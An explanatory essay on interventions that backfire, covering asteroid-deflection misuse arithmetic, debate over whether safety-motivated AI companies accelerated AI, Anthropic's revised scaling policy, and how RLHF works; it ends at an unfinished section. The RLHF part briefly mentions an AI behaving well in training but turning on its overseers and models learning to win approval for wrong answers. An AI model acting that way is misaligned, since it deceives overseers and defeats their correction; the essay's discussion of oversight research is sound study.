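# When work to reduce a risk makes it worse, and how cause-prioritisation models treat this

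## How priority estimates are built, with asteroid deflection as an example

Cause prioritisation means comparing problems by how much good additional work on each would do. A donor with a fixed sum, or a graduate with one career, cannot take on malaria, nuclear war and factory farming all at once, so people who do this work try to put such choices on a common measure. It developed mainly within effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of helping others that do the most good. Organisations that regularly do it include the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the research group Rethink Priorities, the donor adviser Founders Pledge, and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice.

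Nearly all such comparisons assume that work on a problem makes the problem smaller, which may not always be true. Critics have accused AI companies founded for safety reasons, and laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, of adding to the risks they set out to reduce. Each accusation has to be judged separately. To see how such accusations, if true, would affect a ranking of problems, one needs to know how people build the ranking.

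### The three factors

The quantity of interest is the good done per extra dollar, or per extra year of work. Nobody can observe that directly. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* therefore breaks it into parts, following a scheme that Coefficient Giving first devised and that staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, helped to refine:

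good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The first bracket is importance, the size of the problem, and the second is tractability, the ease of making progress on it. (80,000 Hours calls these "scale" and "solvability".) The third is neglectedness, which is higher when fewer people work on the problem, because an extra dollar is then a larger proportional increase in resources. When the three are multiplied, the intermediate units cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar.

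Suppose that solving a disease completely would be worth a million years of healthy life, that the world spends $10 million a year on it, and that doubling this sum would solve a tenth of the problem. Each per cent of the problem solved is then worth 10,000 healthy years, each per cent of extra resources solves a tenth of a per cent of the problem, and each extra dollar raises resources by a hundred-thousandth of a per cent. Multiplying these three figures gives a hundredth of a healthy year per dollar, or one year for $100.

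Most real problems have no such tidy figures, and priority estimates rely heavily on three further ideas. Expected value is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, summed over the outcomes. 80,000 Hours scores tractability this way, so a one-in-ten chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as a certain reduction of a tenth. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the intervention. If another donor would have paid for the same vaccine, the first donor's money achieved less than the vaccine did. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and people who give great weight to future generations often use it to measure importance.

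### Adding the harm term

An intervention can turn out well or badly, so an estimate of its expected effect needs two terms:

expected effect = (probability of helping × size of help) − (probability of harming × size of harm)

If a project has a 30% chance of doing 100 units of good, a 10% chance of doing 400 units of harm, and otherwise no effect, its expected effect is 30 − 40, or −10. An analyst who leaves out the possible harm gets +30 and may put the project near the top of the list. The sign of an intervention is whether its total effect, compared with not doing it, is good or bad, so this analyst has assumed a positive sign. Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether the total effect is good or bad. It differs from uncertainty about size, since someone who thinks a project does between 5 and 500 units of good is quite sure of its sign despite being very unsure of its value.

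The algebra of the three factors allows a negative number, but the scoring used in practice does not. The 80,000 Hours solvability scale runs from "0.01% of the problem solved" to 100%, and because the scores are logarithms, no score could represent a project that makes the problem worse. Analysts also leave the harm term out of real estimates for reasons that go well beyond this arithmetic and need separate treatment.

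A backfire is an intervention that increases the harm it was meant to reduce or causes a greater one elsewhere. It may raise the risk it targets, in which case tractability is negative, because adding resources leaves less of the problem solved. Or it may lower the targeted risk but raise a different one. All three factors in the product can then be correct and the estimate still wrong, because the analyst was not scoring the problem that got worse. Skeptic magazine retells an ancient example of this that Carl Sagan liked. The people of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily, drained a marsh to improve public health, but the marsh had also kept their enemies out, and the enemies came in once it was gone.

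The remaining possibility is that the effort achieves its goal but the goal is not good. In that case, importance has the wrong sign. 80,000 Hours notes that some people doubt that general economic growth is good, because it may speed up climate change or the invention of dangerous technologies. If they are right, a programme to raise growth does more damage the better it works, and evidence about its effectiveness would not reveal the mistake.

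### Sagan and Ostro's objection to deflecting asteroids

Asteroid deflection is a good example because one side of the calculation has actual figures. In the early 1990s, some scientists and weapons laboratories called for technology to deflect any asteroid or comet on a collision course with Earth. Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell, and Steven Ostro, a scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, replied in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994) that such technology might create a worse danger than the one it removed.

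Sagan and Ostro argued that anyone who can nudge an approaching object off a path that hits Earth can also nudge a harmless one onto such a path. They granted that the second task is harder, though not by orders of magnitude. The method under discussion at the time was a series of nuclear explosions just above the asteroid's surface. They gave the example of the asteroid 1991 OA, which explosions totalling about 60 megatons could turn towards Earth at its approach in 2070. Astronomers then knew of about 100 comparable asteroids up to a kilometre across, which might provide one usable object in a century. Sagan and Ostro expected a full survey to list about 2,000, which might shorten the wait to a few years.

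They compared this with the natural danger. They estimated that it would take an object about 1.5 kilometres wide to cause a global catastrophe, that such an impact would likely kill more than a billion people, and that the odds of one in the next century were one in a few thousand. They wrote that misuse had "unknown but probably much higher annual probabilities". To support "probably much higher", they noted that the twentieth century had produced Hitler and Stalin, and that in 1945 Hitler had ordered the destruction of what his own people would need to survive.

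The argument reduces to an inequality. Let n be the probability per century of a natural impact of the relevant size, f the share of that probability which deflection removes, and m the probability of an impact, deliberate or accidental, that would not have happened without the technology. Without deflection the risk is n. With it, the risk is n × (1 − f) + m, to a close approximation when the numbers are this small. Deflection therefore helps only if

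n × f > m

This treats a natural and an artificial impact as equally bad. If one would do more damage than the other, each side has to be multiplied by the damage from one impact of its kind.

### The misuse probability at which the sign flips

Estimates of the natural impact rate have barely changed since 1994. The Space.com report *Earth is safe from a devastating asteroid impact for 1,000 years (probably)* cites NASA researchers' estimate that an object at least one kilometre across hits Earth about once every 700,000 years, or a 1 in 7,000 chance per century. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the near-Earth object population, gives a slightly higher rate of one impact every 570,000 to 660,000 years.

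Astronomers now know much more about the individual objects, and a long-run average is the right figure for n only if nobody has looked. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) reports that observers had found 874 asteroids larger than a kilometre and had an estimated 50 still to find. The US National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023) states that none of those already found is a current threat. If the missing asteroids account for a roughly proportional share of the average risk, only about 5.4% of it (50/924) remains for the coming century. The estimate fell because astronomers learned where nearly all of these asteroids are going, not because any were deflected.

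Smaller objects, those over 140 metres across, can devastate a region. *NEOMOD 3* estimates that one hits Earth every 19,000 to 24,000 years on average. NASA counts 11,373 found and estimates that about 14,000, more than half, are still undiscovered.

The table gives the break-even value of m, calculated from these figures, for a deflection system that would stop half of the remaining threats and for one that would stop nine in ten. Both values of f are illustrative, since nobody has measured f.

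| Objects | Average risk per century | Share of objects not yet found | Remaining risk, n | Break-even m if f = 0.5 | Break-even m if f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km, ignoring the survey | 1 in 7,000 | – | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Over 1 km, after the survey | 1 in 7,000 | 5.4% | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| Over 140 m, after the survey | 1 in 215 | 55% | 1 in 390 | 1 in 780 | 1 in 430 |

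Most people would call a misuse probability of 1 in 50,000 per century negligible. At that probability, deflection of large asteroids easily passes the test if there has been no survey. Once the survey is nearly complete, the same technology adds more risk than it removes, because the survey has left little risk for deflection to reduce, while the risk of misuse hasn't changed.

The bottom row makes deflection look much better, but it assumes that natural and artificial impacts do equal damage, which is hard to believe for smaller asteroids. Natural impacts happen at random locations. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* that an object of 140 to 200 metres coming down over the ocean might kill nobody, whereas one near the top of that range has a small chance of affecting a million people if it strikes a densely populated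 region. An attacker would choose which region to hit. If an aimed impact did a hundred times the damage of an average random one, the break-even at f = 0.5 would fall from 1 in 780 to 1 in 78,000.

Doubts about the natural impact rate matter much less than doubts about m. Nugent and colleagues estimate about 9 impacts by objects over 140 metres per 100,000 years, roughly double the rate in *NEOMOD 3*. Their estimate comes from a simulation in which 3 of 5 million objects hit Earth, and two or four hits would have made it a third lower or higher. These differences shift the break-even point by a factor of about two. For m there is no simulation and no record of past cases, and reasonable people could differ by a factor of a thousand.

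### Search now, build later

Sagan and Ostro supported Spaceguard, a proposed asteroid survey whose planners promised to find more than 95% of the kilometre-sized objects within 30 years for $300 million. But they wanted work on deflection to wait until someone found an object that needed deflecting. They reasoned that warning would probably come many decades ahead, and that by then the means of deflection would be cheaper and safer.

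This argument compares a standing deflection system with one built only when there is a reason to build it. The f in the inequality should therefore be only the share of threats that a standing system would stop and a late-built one would not. NASA's *10 Things You Should Know About Planetary Defense* says that a decade or more of notice would likely leave time to launch a mission. If nine threats in ten came with that much notice, a standing system that stops half of the others would have an f of 0.05, and the break-even for large asteroids would drop to about 1 in 2.6 million per century. Waiting also shrinks the harm term, because the dangerous technology would then be built only in the unlikely event that someone needs it.

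There are two arguments against waiting. The first is that long-period comets, which come from far beyond the outermost planet, can be detected only a few months before they arrive. Sagan and Ostro thought comets of all kinds might make up as much as a quarter of the serious hazard, but they also judged that civilisation could not afford a defence against the long-period ones. If they are right, f would be close to zero for these comets whatever anyone decides. The second and more serious argument is that an untested method may fail when it is needed.

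Searching for asteroids also carries some risk, because an attacker could pick one from the same catalogue that astronomers use to identify harmless asteroids. In 1994 the catalogue was mostly blank. It is now nearly complete for the largest objects, which turned out to number fewer than 1,000 rather than 2,000. The catalogue is useless to an attacker who has no means of pushing an asteroid, which is another reason to assess search and deflection together rather than score them as separate projects.

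### International control

Another reply is to accept the technology and try to lower m by deciding who may use it. Sagan and Ostro considered sharing deflection technology among many nations, so that one could undo another's misuse, and restricting it to the United Nations. They thought both "wildly unrealistic at present".

According to the National Science and Technology Council, the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs endorsed the creation of an International Asteroid Warning Network and a Space Mission Planning Advisory Group in 2014. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) credits UN bodies and the warning networks with a vital role in coordinating information about the asteroid 2024 YR4. These bodies are useful, but they warn and advise rather than control deflection. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* lists stricter options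 for anyone who takes the threat seriously: allowing deflection only by international consortia, and requiring exact deflection paths to be shared with other spacefaring countries. Such openness would make it harder to disguise an attack as a rescue, but it would do little to stop a government that no longer cared about being seen.

### How hard misuse would be

Founders Pledge does not take the threat very seriously, and its case is the fullest modern answer to Sagan and Ostro. It argues that being able to deflect an asteroid away from Earth does not entail being able to aim one at Earth. A defender can send the asteroid anywhere else, so almost any sufficient push will do. An attacker has to hit one small moving target, which takes precise tracking and repeated corrections, and the defenders can push the asteroid off course again in the meantime.

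The other half of the case is that attackers would have little motive to use an asteroid. It is a slow weapon, usable once, hard to hide, and liable to wreck the attacker's own country. A state with nuclear missiles gains little from it. For a group that wanted to kill everyone, Founders Pledge argues, contagious biological weapons would be far cheaper. This last point makes an asteroid attack less likely, and it also lowers m in another way, because m counts only the risk that the technology adds. If the rare actor with both the wish and the means to end civilisation would otherwise use a pathogen, the asteroid option changes the method but leaves the total danger about the same. After reading these arguments, 80,000 Hours revised its profile of space governance, which had relied on Sagan.

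These arguments make it quite implausible that the risk of misuse is "much higher" than the natural risk as Sagan and Ostro stated it. It is less clear whether they bring m below 1 in 260,000 per century, let alone 1 in 2.6 million. Founders Pledge speaks of a "low likelihood" but gives no number, and a likelihood that is low by ordinary standards could still exceed these thresholds. Some of its own evidence also counts against a very low m. It cites a RAND study of space weapons which found that an attacker willing to wait a month or two could routinely find asteroids suitable for blasts of tens of kilotons to many megatons. RAND added that such a weapon would take months to arrive and that nuclear powers would have little use for it. Founders Pledge also accepts that the danger may grow if people settle other parts of the solar system, where moving asteroids could become routine industry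 and an attacker need not live on the planet under attack.

### What the tests since 2022 change

On 26 September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft, with a mass of about 570 kilograms, hit Dimorphos, a body some 150 metres across that orbits the larger asteroid Didymos. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes. Nugent and colleagues report that it changed Dimorphos's speed by 2.6 millimetres per second. With years of warning, a change of that order could be enough to make an asteroid of similar size miss Earth.

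The test raises f for smaller asteroids without using nuclear explosives, which removes part of Sagan and Ostro's concern, although they held that their analysis applied to other methods too. It raises f much less for large ones. A kilometre-wide asteroid of the same density has about 300 times the mass of Dimorphos, so an identical push would change its speed by less than a hundredth of a millimetre per second. *Space Safety Programme*, the European Space Agency's account of its own work, claims an ability to deflect only asteroids smaller than one kilometre, and only with more than two years' notice. Such a deflection is technically possible, but nobody has the equipment ready. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that humanity had no way at present to deflect the thousands of mid-sized asteroids still untracked. The world therefore has a tested method but no standing system,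 which is close to what Sagan and Ostro recommended.

Hera, a European spacecraft sent to inspect the damage, has since reached the pair, and its team presented first findings on 25 November 2026. According to a Russian-language report, *Зонд Hera приблизлся к астероиду Диморф и показал новые детальные снимки* (2026), the crater is the size of a stadium and spans the full width of Dimorphos. One side of the asteroid is flattened, it now tumbles chaotically, and hundreds of previously unknown boulders, each several metres across, circle the pair. Researchers had discussed a crater, a change of shape and no visible change as alternatives, and had not expected such a mixture. A defender can accept an unpredictable result as long as the asteroid misses Earth, but an attacker needs it to hit, so these findings give some support to the view that aiming is the harder task.

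Deflection may become more predictable. Hera's measurement of the mass of Dimorphos will help researchers work out how much momentum the collision transferred and predict how other asteroids would respond, according to *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). Better predictions would make it more reliable to deflect an asteroid away from Earth, but would also remove one of the obstacles to aiming one at Earth. Defenders, whose task was already easier, would probably benefit most, but any such measurement would help attackers too.

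## AI companies founded for the sake of safety

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable AI systems in the world. People who feared that such systems might one day kill or disempower humanity helped to found, fund and staff all three. Critics say that these people brought the danger closer. If they are right, an effort to reduce risk has backfired on a very large scale. Defenders reply that others would have built the same systems with less care. Astronomers could estimate the natural risk from asteroids, but nobody has measured the risk from AI either with these companies or without them. The evidence is mostly historical, and covers what the founders did, what reasons they gave and how rivals responded.

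### The three foundings

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Legg had already given talks warning about the risks of AGI, according to *What just happened?* (2026), a history of the three companies by Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of an AI catastrophe, introduced the company to Peter Thiel, who made the first large investment. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who funds work on AI risk, later took a stake of about 1%. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

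OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, did not trust Google-owned DeepMind to reach AGI first. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI $30 million on the advice of Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker at the time. According to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano while both were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both also did safety research at OpenAI.

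In 2021 Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives and started Anthropic, which they said would put safety first. Tallinn invested in the first round, as did Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a leading donor to effective altruism, later bought $500 million of non-voting shares. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 the company wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in what AI can do. But a month later journalists obtained its pitch to investors, in which it proposed to build a model ten times more capable than any then available, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months.

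### From a new laboratory to a race

The accusation is that a new laboratory adds a competitor, its results show others what is possible and draw in money, and rivals then change course to keep up.

The founding of these companies is good evidence that safety concerns added competitors. Distrust of DeepMind led people to start OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI led people to start Anthropic. The same worries might have produced critics or regulators instead. Ngo adds that Amodei, by racing on OpenAI's behalf, did much to create the rival he now wants Anthropic to beat.

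OpenAI mainly demonstrated that scaling up AI models makes them more capable. Its first language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text, was GPT-1, which was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. Amodei pushed for larger versions, in significant part for safety reasons. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model that could have a meaningful conversation with people about human values and learn from their feedback. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion. Amodei wanted ten thousand of Nvidia's most powerful chips to train it, at a time when a project using a few dozen was considered large.

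Amodei argued, with the support of OpenAI's leaders, that the company should scale as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, which would give it time to make the model safe before anyone else caught up. Some colleagues thought a gradual approach would be more measured. The plan depended on OpenAI delaying release, but in June 2020 the company opened GPT-3 to outside developers. Amodei and several future founders of Anthropic had also published a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters. Ngo credits the paper with alerting many academics to the possibility of AGI.

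Investment came in two waves. In April 2019 OpenAI researchers showed an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, who had been the holdout at Microsoft. Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that the demonstration swayed him just enough for Microsoft's $1 billion investment to go ahead. The second and far larger wave came after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Ngo calls the launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI, and he traces ChatGPT back to WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Several safety-minded researchers had joined the WebGPT project because a model that can look things up might be more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". In the first nine months of 2025, AI investment accounted for 39% of growth in US real GDP, though that figure does not show how much of the boom would have happened anyway.

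DeepMind is the best-documented case of a rival changing course. Its senior researchers had mostly expected AGI to come from agents that learn by acting in simulated worlds, and they paid little attention to GPT-1 or GPT-2. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, joined in October 2019. In *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, Sebastian Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, and although he could not reveal this to his new colleagues, he could tell them to hurry. He also reproduced a paper he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough". Hassabis thought language was of limited value to a system with no experience of the world. Irving replied that text contains the knowledge of people who do have that experience. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's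 first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human ratings of its answers, and Ngo considers Sparrow important for Google's later Gemini models.

Hao gives more weight to GPT-3, whose release at about the same time convinced DeepMind to put more resources into language models. If GPT-3 would have been enough by itself, Irving's move sped DeepMind up by some months at most. In both accounts, the influence on DeepMind came from OpenAI.

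GPT-3 had less effect at other companies than one might expect. Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders rejected the plan. Meta's leaders turned down similar requests from their researchers, and the large Chinese companies treated language models as one research project among many. All of them changed their minds soon after ChatGPT was released. This is the strongest evidence in the whole chain, because the executives had already seen GPT-3 and declined to act, and their reversal followed a single identifiable event.

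### How much sooner?

None of this settles how long the world would otherwise have waited. Hao concludes that only OpenAI, with its billionaire backers and Altman's talent for raising money, could have set off the race. Some critics from within the AI safety community guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. They think that scaling up GPT and founding a second company to compete with OpenAI each did more harm than any later safety work could make up for. They acknowledge that they are arguing one side of the case. They also believe that nobody will ever be able to control AGI well enough to make it safe. On that view, careful developers do very little good, and almost any acceleration does net harm.

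Ngo is more cautious about the size of the effect. He thinks Hao is wrong that only OpenAI could have produced large language models, because computing power keeps getting cheaper and a project that needs a billionaire's funding in one decade may need only a university department's budget in the next. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design on which all the GPT models are based. Safety researchers were also not the only people at OpenAI who wanted scale, since Sutskever was keen to test his own ideas about it and Altman wanted to make the biggest possible bet. The safety researchers were divided too. Mallaby lists Christiano among those who favoured aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported it.

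Ngo argues that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not hold great power. He attributes this tendency largely to motivated reasoning. One of his examples is Anthropic's first paper, which presented its work as directly addressing the problem of making AI safe. He points out that the company's researchers were building a general-purpose assistant in order to have something to make safe. He does not claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world, because he does not trust himself to reason reliably about effects on that scale.

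### What the defenders say

The oldest defence is that someone else would have built these systems anyway, and less carefully. Ngo replies that when ChatGPT came out, the most likely "someone else" was another of these three companies, whose researchers also cited safety and also reasoned that others would go ahead without them. If each company races because of the other two, the argument may be true for each one but not for all three together. Google's record before 2022 is also evidence that a replacement would not necessarily have been reckless, since Google had the transformer and the computing power but held back. The defence is much stronger after ChatGPT, because by then companies with no particular interest in catastrophic risk were spending heavily.

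Tallinn has defended his investment in Anthropic on narrower grounds. He argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that if he had declined, venture capitalists would probably have funded the company from the start. His returns also pay for safety work, which the world needs most if AI advances quickly. This is a good account of what one investor's money changed, but it doesn't address whether the founders should have started the company. Tallinn thinks it fair to ask what would happen if everyone in his position followed the same policy, and he grants that having investors known for their concern about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit. Another weakness of his policy is that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so if dangerous AI arrives very soon, much of the money may come too late. Tallinn says that sign uncertainty regularly comes up when his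 grantmaking fund debates what to support.

A third defence is that the companies should be weighed against the movement's other effects. In 2026 people who work on capacity-building, which means recruiting and training people to work on catastrophic risks, argued over whether their field had done more harm than good. One of them suggested that if the three companies count as its products, its record is probably strongly negative. Others replied that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it with everything else it produced, including a public record of warnings going back years and a body of people whom others now consult about AI. Without the movement, they argued, the world would have faced the same technology a little later and with much less idea of what to do about it.

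The reply is right about how to count the effects, but it doesn't show whether they are good or bad overall, and one of the people who made it still found a negative total "pretty plausible". He thought the average mattered less than the differences between programmes. He expected harm from those that steer people towards jobs where the incentives favour building more powerful AI, and benefit from those that help others understand what is happening. Past harm is also a poor guide to the effect of new programmes, because so much money already flows into AI for other reasons that a few more recruits can hardly speed it up the way OpenAI's founders did.

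### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

If the case for these companies is that they are more careful than their replacements would have been, their promises are evidence of whether this is true. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first document of its kind. It set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the safeguards were not ready.

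Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it has moved its most demanding safeguards into the recommendations. Under the February terms, it still promises to delay its most powerful models if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its competitors with similarly powerful models can make such an argument and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. The company argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive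 made the same point to TIME, saying it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The old pledge was never entirely unconditional, though many people had taken it to be. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), point to an escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to any case where another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

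Anthropic's staff had encouraged the stricter reading. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, telling a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the sceptic must not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

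Mowshowitz infers that Anthropic's commitments are statements of intent, which outsiders should trust only as far as they trust its leaders. He sees a pattern, because employees had earlier given people the impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, some of those people made career decisions on that basis, and Anthropic then advanced it. Yet few of the critics wanted the company to keep the pledge just because it had made it. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that a company should face consequences for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that seriously hurt the company. The same standard can be applied to the pauses that AI companies announced later in 2026.

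Karnofsky draws nearly the opposite lesson. He never wanted such policies to make careful companies slow down alone. He expects a long period in which nobody can show that the risks are low or convince the public that they are high, and he thinks a company that paused during that period would seem to be raising a false alarm. He thinks the policy should be judged by the work it forced people to do. He believes that without something very like it, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to users seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and has a financial interest in the company through her, but outsiders can easily check some of the policy's effects. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Williams and Freund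 count 11 other companies that have now done so, and describe these frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. They also worry that the same companies will now copy Anthropic's retreat.

The change should lower people's estimates of how much Anthropic would give up for safety, unless they already doubted, as Williams and Freund did, that it would ever pause. It is weaker evidence about whether the company does more good than harm, because that depends on how it compares with the company that would have taken its place, which might never have made any pledge.

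### What the verdict depends on

Two unknown quantities do most of the work in this dispute. One is a, the number of months by which the foundings brought powerful AI forward. The other is s, the share of the risk that disappears because the companies in the lead are more careful than their replacements would have been. Some invented numbers show how they interact. Suppose that other companies, moving at their own slower pace, would have produced a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, and that each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 percentage points. The risk with the three companies, in per cent, is then

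(20 + 0.1 × a) × (1 − s)

and the foundings did good overall only if the result is below 20. The table gives the change in risk in percentage points, with a plus sign where the foundings did harm.

| Months of acceleration, a | s = 2% | s = 10% | s = 20% | Break-even s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +0.2 | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| 24 | +2.0 | +0.2 | −2.1 | 10.7% |
| 48 | +4.3 | +2.3 | −0.2 | 19.4% |

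If the founders brought AI forward by six months, they had to make it only about 3% safer to do more good than harm, but if they brought it forward by four years, they had to make it nearly 20% safer. Reasonable people can hold any of these views, since the acceleration, a, depends on what Google would have done without ChatGPT, and the safety gain, s, depends on how companies that never existed would have behaved. s could also be negative. If an extra competitor leads every company to cut corners on safety, as it does in some formal models of technology races, then the foundings did harm even if they didn't speed up AI.

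The harm done by each lost month is also open to dispute. Altman and Christiano both argued that early progress uses up an overhang, meaning unused inputs such as computing power that could otherwise allow a sudden and dangerous jump later. If they are right, a month of acceleration in 2020 did less harm than losing a full month, and may even have helped. Halving the monthly harm in the example roughly halves the break-even for 24 months, to 5.7%. Ngo thinks the argument was self-defeating in practice, because progress slows later only if some input remains scarce, and people concerned about safety found reasons to speed up nearly all of them, including algorithms, investment and public awareness. Altman, who had cited the overhang in computing power as a reason for haste, later sought enormous sums for new chip factories.

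The example also applies to the argument about capacity-building. With 24 months of acceleration and companies only 2% safer than their replacements, the risk rises by 2 points. If the wider movement's warnings and research then cut the remaining risk by a tenth, the total falls to about 19.8%, slightly below where it started. That would count in favour of the movement as a whole, but it would not excuse the companies unless the warnings and research could not have happened without them.

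## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Part of the case against the three AI companies concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers at OpenAI developed as a first step towards controlling AI systems more capable than people. RLHF later helped turn language models into products with a hundred million users. Critics see it as a clear example of safety research that sped up AI, but one of its main developers thinks his work brought powerful AI forward by only a few days.

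### How the method works

A language model trained only to predict text will continue whatever it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions, since web pages contain both. Developers usually correct this in stages. They first train the model to imitate good answers written by people, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The model then writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer.

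From these comparisons the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score, r. They commonly assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance is 50% with equal scores, 73% with a one-point lead, and 88% with a two-point lead. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

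In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying far from the starting model discourages strange text that happens to score well. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read. The method's weakness is that the language model learns to write what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers.

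### What researchers hoped it would lead to

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano explains why he worked on the method from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI safe was for people to judge a system's actions and train it to take the kind they rated highly. He also expected simple versions to run into problems, perhaps fatal ones, because people can't easily judge the consequences of complicated actions and a system might behave well in training but turn on its overseers later. He wanted other researchers to work on these problems, but most of those he talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical. A working version of RLHF would remove that objection.

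The planned next step was scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, in which a person uses AI assistants to split a hard question into easier ones. Irving proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people assess the next system. All three need a way to train models on human judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect, and RLHF provides one.

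Christiano considered starting with simulated feedback, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him to use feedback from real people straight away. In the first experiments, agents learned simple behaviours in toy environments. Irving's team completed a version for language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano's team refined it until it seemed ready for products.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

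The product version was InstructGPT. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples.

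Ngo cites the first of these results against Christiano in *What just happened?*, but mistakenly adds that the larger model had gone through supervised fine-tuning. It was ordinary GPT-3. The chart Ngo relies on shows how often people preferred each model's answers to those of a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, which serves only as the baseline. The difference matters because Christiano claims that imitating good examples works nearly as well as RLHF. InstructGPT had both kinds of training and GPT-3 had neither, so the result shows that the two together were very valuable, but not how much RLHF contributed. Ngo also relays a caution from the researcher Beth Barnes that InstructGPT had probably overfitted to its raters.

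ChatGPT combined InstructGPT's techniques with much of the code of WebGPT, a browsing model. Ngo says WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training. A UBS study estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after launch, according to a Reuters report that Habryka quoted in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

### Days or months

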